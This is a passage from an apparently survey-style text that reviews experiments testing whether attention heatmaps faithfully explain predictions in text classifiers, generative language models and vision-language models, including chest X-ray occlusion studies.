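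An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a review has four positions with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and the third word is "waste". If each vector holds information about only its own word, the positions might contribute scores for "negative" of 0, 0, 4 and 0, which gives a weighted sum of 2.8. Swapping the weights of the first and third positions cuts the sum to 0.4. If the recurrent network has already spread the information from "waste" across the text, the scores might instead be 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0. The same swap then lowers the sum only from 1.06 to 0.94, because every position holds nearly the same evidence.

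Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. In simplified form, with *α* for the original weights and *α̃* for the new ones, the search was:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the predicted probabilities. The limit *ε* on this change was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. For the review with "waste", it found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Texts with one dominant weight were only slightly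 harder to manipulate.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model found signs of diabetes in a discharge summary, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest a few words, such as the name of the disease or a drug, might be such strong evidence that the model has to attend to them. So the same architecture can depend heavily on its attention weights for one class and hardly at all for another.

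The shuffling test and the search support different conclusions. If randomly rearranging the attention weights doesn't change a prediction, the particular weights did little to produce it, and a heatmap that singles out one word is misleading. A successful search shows only that some other set of weights would have produced the same prediction.

### Removing the largest weights first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently used a test that is easier for attention weights to pass. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of whether each vector still represents its own word. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. In the earlier example of "a dull film", setting the weight on "dull" to zero would leave weights of 0.27 on "a" and 0.73 on "film".

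They trained 24 models, six designs on each of four datasets. One dataset contained questions to sort into ten topics, and the others contained film, product and business reviews to sort by rating. Half the designs had a single attention layer over words. The other half, called hierarchical attention networks, first combined words into sentences and then gave each sentence a weight. Within each half, one design used a recurrent network, one mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and one did no mixing.

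Serrano and Smith first removed a single attention weight, either the largest or a random one. Removing the largest nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and most exceptions involved weights that were almost equal. This is evidence in favour of attention as an explanation. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In the hierarchical recurrent models, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same predicted class after either removal, even though the top sentence often held a sizeable share of the attention because these models usually weighted ten or fewer sentences.

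They then removed weights in descending order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals, because the positions that decided the class should come first. They compared the attention order with a random order, an order based on the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight, and an order based on the product of gradient and weight.

The attention order usually beat the random order. In all 16 models that mixed words, however, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more, and in ten of them it needed fewer for more than half of the texts. In models without mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

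Attention did better at picking a single position. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the position with the largest weight changed the class more often than removing only the position with the largest gradient. The gradient's advantage therefore came from texts where several positions had to be removed to change the class. Attention may give a reasonable hint about the single most influential position, but it is weaker evidence that the five brightest words are the reason for the class.

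With every ranking, Serrano and Smith had to remove surprisingly many positions before the model's predicted class changed. For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their class until nearly every position was gone. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to the recurrent network. The class changed much sooner in models that mixed information only between neighbouring words, and sooner still in models with no mixing. Repetition in the texts is another likely reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

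Repetition in the text also limits the test. When two sentences are each sufficient for the predicted class, removing one does not change it, so a class that stays the same after one removal is weak evidence against the heatmap. Comparing the rankings gives better evidence, because both were tested on the same repetitive texts and removing items in gradient order still changed the class after fewer removals than attention order did.

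### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace had changed the weights.

In a working classifier, the attention layer computes the weights from the text, and training adjusts that layer together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed the layer and chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that a trained model would produce such weights, and they had acknowledged that their alternatives might be unlikely. Their search was also loosely constrained, because the classifier reduces all the tokens in a text, 179 in the dataset's average film review, to one number. Many different sets of weights must therefore give the same result, much as in the non-uniqueness proof above.

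Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding an alternative explanation does not make the original one false, because attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. Suppose a model reads the review "A dull film with a wasted cast", and either "dull" or "wasted" would be enough for a negative label. If the model put its weight on "dull", other weights that favour "wasted" would give the same label, but that does not show that the model ignored "dull".

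The argument works well against the search but less well against the shuffling test, because if almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same prediction, the model's own arrangement explains little. For that case, Wiegreffe and Pinter instead proposed checking first whether the model needs attention at all. They ran four tests on the same kind of recurrent classifier.

**Equal weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of each classifier that gave every position the same weight, and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Equal weights reduced the score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB film reviews. The score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 for single sentences, and by less than 0.01 for the two news tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks from their later tests, remarking that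 "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That is a fair point about attention as a mechanism, but it does little to help users, because a heatmap from the news classifier would look just as meaningful as one from the diabetes classifier. Users could tell the difference only by training the equal-weight version as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed only in their random seeds, to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed similar for single sentences but varied a great deal for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries were therefore less remarkable than they had seemed.

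One experiment took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and imposed them, frozen, on a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve the simpler model's predictions.

**An adversarial model.** Instead of choosing weights text by text, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while moving its weights away. For each text it minimised

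$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original model, KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and a larger *λ* pushes the weights further apart. They then imposed the adversary's weights on the simple model too. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores with each set of weights.

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
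|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. On single sentences and film reviews, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Anaemia was the exception, partly because the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the originals there. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the words, which an adversary cannot easily imitate.

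The frozen-weight test measures whether the weights mark informative words, not whether the recurrent model relied on them. An adversary could learn to copy the information in "dull" to the position of "film" and then put its weight on "film". Those weights would accurately reflect the adversary's computation but be useless to a simple model that sees only the word "film". The adversary's poor scores therefore do not prove that its attention was unfaithful.

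The adversarial test also gave some support to Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and still had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original model's. This adversary was a complete trained model, so the objection to detached weights does not apply to it. However, very different weights appeared only when training rewarded divergence. A model trained only to imitate the predictions, with *λ* set to zero, ended up with weights similar to the original's, at an average divergence of 0.043 on film reviews.

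### What the two sides mean by "explanation"

The two papers partly use different standards, so they contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace want to know which inputs were responsible for the output. They argue that if other attention weights would have produced the same output, nobody can say that the model made its prediction *because* it attended to certain words. They add that a model should highlight every possible explanation when there are several, though they allow that others might accept one sufficient explanation.

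Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers require an explanation only to be plausible, not faithful. By that standard, a second explanation doesn't undermine the first, and explanations should be tested by asking people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative weights are a problem if an explanation must show how inputs lead to outputs. They confirm that such weights exist for some tasks, and say that anyone seeking the one true, faithful explanation in attention should therefore be cautious.

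The two papers' findings on faithfulness are closer than their titles suggest. Neither supports treating the brightest words in a recurrent classifier's heatmap as the cause of its prediction without further checks. The results also vary so much by task that a general verdict on attention is not very useful. The case for a heatmap is strongest where equal weights reduce accuracy, as with diabetes, and weakest where they make no difference, as with the news articles.

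Serrano and Smith's removal results are harder to dismiss with Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections, because Serrano and Smith removed weights the model had computed instead of constructing an alternative set. They compared removing weights in order of size with removing them in other orders. Their more moderate conclusion, that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, fits most of the evidence from 2019.

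### Shifting attention in generative models

None of the three papers tested a model that writes text. Such models choose each token from tens of thousands of options. Serrano and Smith warned that counting how many attention weights can be removed before the output changes would be too crude a test for these models, because almost any edit might change the next word. Later researchers have therefore measured smaller changes in prediction or asked questions for which they already knew the source of the answer.

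Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether small grammatical tokens help a model to carry information across a sentence. They studied articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. To raise the attention on these tokens, they added a constant *δ* to their scores before the softmax step, in every head and layer:

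$$A'=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B\right),\qquad B_j=\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is grammatical}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With *δ* at 2, the average weight on a grammatical token five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The intervention therefore moved only a small part of the total attention.

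The extra attention brought no reliable benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't cause it. Their experiment only partly supports this. They confirmed the increase in attention at a distance of five tokens but not at 40 to 90 tokens, where they report much of the null result. They give the outcomes as percentage-point changes in "degradation", but they use that word for both the decline of attention with distance and worse predictions, so it is not entirely clear what the changes measure. They also changed all the heads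 in the same direction, so harm in some heads could have masked a benefit in others.

A second experiment placed a target fact among three similar distractors and tested whether the model ranked the right name first. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Between distances of five and 80 tokens, average attention fell by about 82% in OPT-1.3B and by about 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so the model that kept more attention also succeeded more often. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless count these success rates as evidence against attention. Stronger evidence against it is that both models improved, from about 36% of trials at ten tokens, as the target moved further away and received less attention. Even this comparison is imperfect, because moving the target also changed the spacing between the facts.

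Inserting new tokens had a clearer effect than raising the attention on existing ones. Added text usually disturbs a prediction, but in GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, commas inserted at likely clause boundaries disturbed it only about a quarter as much as random words inserted at random positions. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a comma helps through the information its vector gathers, which extra attention to an existing comma does not change. The comparison varies both the token and its position, so it supports this idea but does not prove it. If they are right, a heatmap does not show the information that makes the comma useful, just as it does not show the value vectors.

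Two other studies measured attention without changing it and found a similar gap. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word. In the cases where models were most likely to use it, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it followed it. The words "do not" received 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The message that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only one that had an effect received less. That comparison used 36 matched cases and a single layer. Both studies averaged over heads, so they are stronger evidence against averaged heatmaps than against maps of individual heads.

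### Patterns that survive scrambling

Researchers also use attention heatmaps to look for linguistic relations. For example, they may take a strong link from "Labradoodle" to "dog" as a sign that a head has learned that a Labradoodle is a dog. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study such relations but came to doubt the method. They shuffled the vectors that represent the words, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, but the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured.

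If a map looks just as meaningful after the relation it is supposed to show has been scrambled, its appearance is not evidence that the model has learned that relation. The same control would be useful for any attention heatmap, because it is easy to run and needs no theory of explanation. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for this result, such as how many maps kept their structure, and do not report how they measured structure or whether anyone judged the maps without knowing which ones were scrambled.

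They also found that vectors in the middle layers had drifted far from the original words, and they argue that this undermines interpretations based on single words. Such interpretations are risky but still possible, since Brunner and colleagues could recover most of the original words from BERT's last layer.

### Heads that do matter

Averages over all heads could hide a few that matter to performance. Kadem and Zheng review experiments that remove one head at a time, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure the loss in performance. Most of BERT's heads contributed little, but some were important and had recognisable functions. More recently, researchers have suppressed toxic text or changed the content of a model's output by intervening on selected heads. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers substitute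 the head's average output.

These results are the best case for examining attention, but they concern heads rather than heatmaps. Removing a head removes both its weights and its value vectors, so a large drop in performance shows that the head mattered, but not whether the words it weighted most were the ones that mattered. Kadem and Zheng also report that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important, so strong colours are a poor guide to which head to examine.

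Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the heatmaps of important heads in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave five language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If a model answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, the second answer must have come from the passage, and a good heatmap should highlight that word. The test therefore has a known right answer, which the 2019 experiments lacked.

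They compared four kinds of map. Two were attribution maps, made with integrated gradients and with feature ablation, which replaces each token with a blank and records the change. The other two showed the attention weights of a single head. One used the most influential head in the last layer. For the other, which they call MechLight, they searched every layer for the head that did most to favour the model's answer over its rival. A head that adds 1.2 to the score of "Ankara" and 0.3 to that of "Newport" gets 0.9 in this search, whereas a head that adds 2 to both gets 0.

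Sun and colleagues scored each map by one divided by the rank it gave the answer word, so a rank of first scores 1 and a rank of fourth scores 0.25. With one contradictory passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation. The last-layer head came last, with a mean of 0.147. With two such passages, the averages were 0.526 for MechLight, 0.436 for integrated gradients and 0.162 for the last-layer head. The best and worst methods both displayed raw attention weights and differed only in how they chose the head.

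The maps were less informative about whether a model had used the passage or its memory. The five highest scores from a MechLight map removed about 16.5% of the uncertainty, compared with 19.8% for feature ablation and roughly 9% for both integrated gradients and the last-layer head. MechLight did best at identifying which of two passages the model had used, but it removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty. In long texts, both attention methods tended to give the earlier passage higher scores, even when the answer came from the later one.

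MechLight is therefore evidence that an attention heatmap can be fairly informative if its maker first finds a head that contributes to the answer. Sun and colleagues did not remove the chosen heads to confirm their importance, and they note that later layers can cancel what a head adds. The search also requires two candidate answers, which are known to researchers who wrote the contradictory passages but usually not to someone who asks a chatbot an open question.

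## Occlusion tests of attention heatmaps over images

An occlusion test hides parts of an input and measures how much the output changes. It suits images because a grey square over one part of a photograph leaves the rest in place, whereas deleting a word can break a sentence. The recent tests are of vision-language models, and several use chest X-rays, where a heatmap that highlights the heart can make an answer about the heart look well founded.

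### From hidden patches to a causal map

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, start with a yes-or-no question about an X-ray, such as whether the heart is enlarged. They record the model's margin, which is the lead of its answer over the alternative. They then cover one small square of the image with grey, ask again and subtract the new margin from the old one:

$$\delta_{r,c}=m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{patch }(r,c)\text{ hidden}}$$

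A large positive shift means the model needed the patch in row *r* and column *c* for its answer, while a negative shift means the patch counted against that answer. Repeating this for every patch in a 16 × 16 grid takes 256 runs per image and produces a causal map of where hiding a patch affected the model's output.

The last step is to rank the patches by shift and by heatmap colour, and to compare the two orders with a rank correlation. The invented example below has four patches and an original margin of 3.0.

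| Patch | Margin when hidden | Shift | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Upper right | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Lower left | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Lower right | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.05 |

The answer depended almost entirely on the upper right patch, but the heatmap would colour the lower left one most strongly. The rank correlation is still 0.4 because the two rankings agree fairly well on the other patches. It would also be 0.4 if every shift were a thousand times smaller, because ranks don't depend on size.

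A deletion test avoids both problems. It hides the most strongly coloured patches together and compares the damage with that from hiding a random region of the same size. The test checks only the brightest part of the map, which is where most readers look.

### Chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan calculated the correlation for five vision-language models. Three were versions of the medical model MedGemma-4B: the original, one with five layers fine-tuned and one with all 34 fine-tuned. The other two were Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model. The heatmaps showed the attention from the last text token to the image, averaged over heads and over the middle layers. The main dataset, PadChest, supplied 637 cases in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the relevant findings. The MedGemma correlations come from 474 of these.

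| Model | Correlation, PadChest | Correlation, VinDr-CXR | Causal map inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | +0.061 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | +0.061 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | +0.053 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | – | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | – | 0.5% | 6.6% |

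The confidence intervals of the four negative correlations all lie below zero, so the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are very weak, since even −0.168 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks. On 300 questions from a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the sign changed. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from the heatmaps about which patches mattered, though the heatmaps did not reliably highlight the wrong patches either.

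The relation was more clearly negative when Sadanandan and Behzadan ranked patches by the size of each shift, ignoring its direction. Raw attention in the three MedGemma versions then scored between −0.20 and −0.26, and attention rollout and integrated gradients did about as badly.

Attention sinks explain little of this for MedGemma if it has as few as Qwen3-VL. Three patches with the highest weights and the lowest importance could lower a rank correlation over 256 patches by only about 0.03. Sinks could matter more for Qwen3-VL because Sadanandan and Behzadan used an 8 × 8 grid for that model to save memory. Three such cells out of 64 could lower the correlation by about 0.13, slightly more than the whole effect they observed.

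LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation on PadChest, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Hiding a patch therefore hardly changed the model's margin, and the rank correlation depends only on the order of these shifts, however small they are. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that a heatmap can be faithful only if the answer depends on the image and hiding the patches with the most attention changes the answer. None of the five models met both conditions.

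They also compared the heatmaps with what radiologists had marked. On PadChest, the original MedGemma's strongest attention covered the radiologists' boxes less well (0.037) than boxes shifted to the side (0.042) or placed at random far away (0.052). On 643 CheXlocalize samples, where radiologists had outlined the findings pixel by pixel, no method put more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the outline.

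As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the same comparison on Grad-CAM attribution maps from two networks trained only to classify chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. Both networks' maps matched the outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, on every measure. But DenseNet's scores were close to those of some MedGemma heatmaps. DenseNet put 20.9% of its map inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best MedGemma heatmap. On whether the brightest point fell inside the outline, DenseNet beat shuffled maps by 12.5 percentage points, and the MedGemma version with five tuned layers beat them by 12.0. The 22% ceiling therefore does not separate the models that passed from those that failed. The paper reports no occlusion correlation for the classifiers, so the control supports the overlap measures but not the occlusion test.

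Low overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline is only weak evidence that the heatmap is unfaithful, because the model may have used other parts of the image. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced which image tokens influenced the answers of several vision-language models and found that highly influential tokens often lay outside the region the question was about.

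Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, dealt with this problem by keeping a question only if the model answered it correctly, if removing the finding from the annotated region with an image editor flipped the answer, and if edits elsewhere left the answer unchanged. These edits showed that the annotated region mattered to the model on the remaining questions. They then tested 11 methods on six models, converted each map to boxes and measured the boxes' overlap with the annotated region as a share of the combined area.

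On ImaGenome, one of the three datasets, the method listed as "attention head" scored 15.9%, rollout 2.7% and ordinary occlusion 22.2%. Attention weighted by gradients scored 39.2%, but only because its boxes covered almost the whole image. Raw attention still did slightly better than chance. About 48% of the area in its boxes lay inside the annotated region, compared with 39% for the boxes that covered nearly everything. Its advantage was similarly small on the other two datasets, at 11% against 8% and 31% against 23%.

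A model can also depend on the right region when no attention heatmap is available. CheXagent, a vision-language model specialised in chest X-rays, does not provide access to its attention over the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the effect of hiding the radiologist's box with that of hiding a random region. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the box reduced the margin by 0.568 more than hiding a random region did. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, which was not distinguishable from zero. They therefore conclude only that looking at these heatmaps is not a reliable way to check whether an answer rests on the right evidence, and they allow that some medical models may still use that evidence.

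### Sharp attention and correct answers

People may also read a heatmap for how concentrated it is, taking one compact bright spot as a sign that the model knows what it is looking at. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens and rescaled it so that the shares *m<sub>s</sub>* of all patches added up to 1. One of their two measures of sharpness was the entropy of these shares:

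$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

Entropy is zero when one patch has all the attention and largest when all patches have equal attention. The second measure was the number of separate bright clusters, not counting the first cluster.

They pooled 3,090 questions, of which 1,000 were about whether an object was present, 2,000 were about counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended. Whether the answer was correct had almost no correlation with the number of clusters (0.001) or with entropy (−0.012). Both confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero, which rules out any relation strong enough to be useful to a reader.

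More elaborate methods extracted a little more from the attention weights. A classifier trained on 11 attention features told correct answers from wrong ones 52% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another, trained on all 32 layers of LLaVA, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time. But a simple classifier using the model's hidden state (the vector at one position in one layer) did so 95.6% of the time for LLaVA, 97.1% for Qwen2-VL and 73.8% for PaliGemma. Attention weights therefore contain some information about errors, but not in a form visible in a heatmap.

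*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three models and 3,090 questions, and reports the same correlations to the third decimal place. The two papers describe one set of experiments, so the second is not a replication.

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its sharpness does not predict success. These losses are hard to judge without knowing how much accuracy would fall if a random 30% of patches were hidden, since that would remove useful content too.

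The two findings are compatible because the masking experiment compares answers to the same question with and without the attended patches, while the correlation compares answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with sharp attention and 50 with diffuse attention, and gets 35 right in each group. Sharpness is then uncorrelated with correctness. But if hiding the attended patches reduces both groups to 30 right answers, the model still needed those patches.

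Attention brings information from the image to the position where the model writes its answer, but later steps can still process it wrongly. Mann and colleagues examined the layer where the correct answer separated most clearly from wrong ones. In all three models, they traced between 48% and 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead at that layer to the feed-forward steps, not to attention. In one of their examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single, highly concentrated cluster, yet it answered "no" although the dog had a collar. Support for the correct answer had grown over the first ten layers before a later layer suppressed it.

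Neither of their measures records where the attention fell, so a sharp spot on the wrong object counts the same as one on the right object. Other researchers who looked at location found a similar gap. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), the deep layers of vision-language models often focus on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention covers the right region but the model's text gives the wrong attribute. Someone who checks an answer by whether the attention covers the right region would miss these errors.

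### Maps that find the evidence

The strongest result in favour of attention comes from Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. They added a small module to Qwen3-VL-8B that attends to the image and passes what it extracts to the model at several points in its reasoning. The combined system correctly answered 83.8% of the questions in V* Bench, which tests fine details in images. Hiding the regions with the most attention lowered its accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, to 36.5%. Hiding the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points.

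These are real attention weights, but they come from the added module, not the model's own attention layers. During training, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the module for matching a map from a separate image model, so its success is weak evidence about ordinary attention. The choice of questions also made the test easier to pass. If a question concerns one small object, hiding that object removes the only evidence, so any map that covers it will pass, and even a map from an unrelated object detector would. A deletion test therefore shows that the model needed the region, but not that the attention weights made the model use it.

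In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) averaged models' own attention over all heads and layers while the models answered questions about charts. They concluded from a deletion test that the resulting maps were faithful. Charts, like V* Bench, may favour such maps because the answer often depends on a small part of the image, such as one bar or label in a chart.

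*AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a method that ignores attention and uses only the probabilities of the model's answers. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands and shows each band to the model alone, asking whether the thing in question is in it. If the probability of "yes" is *p<sub>i</sub>* for row *i* and *p<sub>j</sub>* for column *j*, the cell where they cross gets the score

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{column}}$$

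If the row has a probability of 0.9 and the column 0.8, the cell scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a column probability of 0.1, the cell would score 0.09. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for ordinary occlusion. The method needs no access to the network's internals, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6 Sol.

The main experiments tested Qwen3-VL-4B on questions it had answered correctly. They covered the eight highest-scoring of 64 image cells and measured how often the answer changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

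| Region hidden | TextVQA, grey | TextVQA, blurred | GQA, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 54.0% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary occlusion | 48.8% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 8.7% | 4.5% |

The paper counts attention as failing this test. That is fair for GQA, where the most attended region mattered no more than a random one. But on TextVQA, hiding the most attended region changed the answer more than twice as often as hiding a random one, so the heatmap did give some information about which regions affected the answer.

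In a second test, the model pointed to an object that a phrase described, and a good map should give the cell it chose a high score. AnswerMap ranked the chosen cell above a random cell 82% of the time. Attention from the best layer did so only 38% of the time, worse than chance. *AnswerMap* attributes this to attention sinks, which take a large share of the attention regardless of the question, as *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) also notes. But attention reached 63% in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, so the failure depends on the model.

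AnswerMap can also help detect when a model reports an object that isn't in the image. When a model said an object was present, the map's highest value distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with a score of 0.833, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In experiments by Mann and colleagues, the sharpness of attention was at chance on the same benchmark. However, when two matching objects are in different rows and columns, AnswerMap also highlights the two empty cells where those rows and columns cross.

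### Choosing the heads

Another way to improve a heatmap is to draw it only from heads that affect the answer. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared images containing an object with edited versions without it, and copied the activity of single heads between the two. A handful of heads accounted for nearly the whole effect, so averaging over hundreds of heads can easily hide them.

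High attention to the image is not enough to identify these heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) describes a stricter test on multiple-choice questions. The test blocks a set of heads from attending to the image, measures how far the probability of the right answer falls, and subtracts the fall for an unrelated image. Heads chosen for their visual role scored 0.125, while whole layers, heads dominated by attention sinks, and random sets of 200 or 400 heads scored no more than 0.025. Without such a control, a researcher could mistake the general damage from disabling many heads for evidence that the chosen ones mattered.

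Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate the effect of each head without disabling it. For every word the model writes, they calculate how much the word's score would fall if the head could not attend to the patches that support it. Let *A<sub>j</sub>* be the weight on token *j*, *G<sub>j</sub>* the rate at which the word's score changes with that weight, and *Ḡ* the average of these rates, weighted by attention. If *R* is the set of helpful patches, the head's score is

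$$s=\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

Suppose a head divides its attention between the text (0.5), a patch with a sheep (0.3) and a patch of grass (0.2), with rates of 0, 2 and −1 for the word "sheep". The attention-weighted average rate is 0.4. Only the sheep patch is helpful, so the head scores 0.3 × (2 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.69. The division accounts for softmax, which would redistribute the sheep patch's 0.3 among the other tokens if that patch were removed. The gradient method of Chefer and colleagues doesn't account for this redistribution.

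For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5, the procedure kept 71 of 1,024 heads. Wahba and colleagues then drew an attribution map from the gradients of those heads. They compared WISH with raw attention on six models and four datasets, using a deletion test and an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first. WISH did better in 47 of the 48 comparisons, but the size of its advantage varied widely. On ImageNet photographs, the deletion score rose from 0.18 to 1.03 for Qwen3-VL but only from 2.12 to 2.14 for BakLLaVA. Because WISH changes both the heads and the quantity it displays, we can't tell from these scores how much the choice of heads contributed.

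*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) gives examples with raw attention weights. When a model had to draw a box around an object described in words, the average attention over the 20 most relevant heads was concentrated on that object. Masking those heads largely removed the concentration and caused the model to put its box in the wrong place. But the average over all heads also highlighted the object in these examples. Averaging over all heads therefore does not always make a heatmap useless, and it may do least harm when the task is to locate a single thing.

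Across these experiments, maps do best when their makers first established a link between the displayed quantity and the answer, as with WISH and AnswerMap, and when the answer depends on one small region. They do worst when they average attention over many heads and the evidence is spread out, or when the model hardly uses the image. According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer.

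### Weaknesses of occlusion

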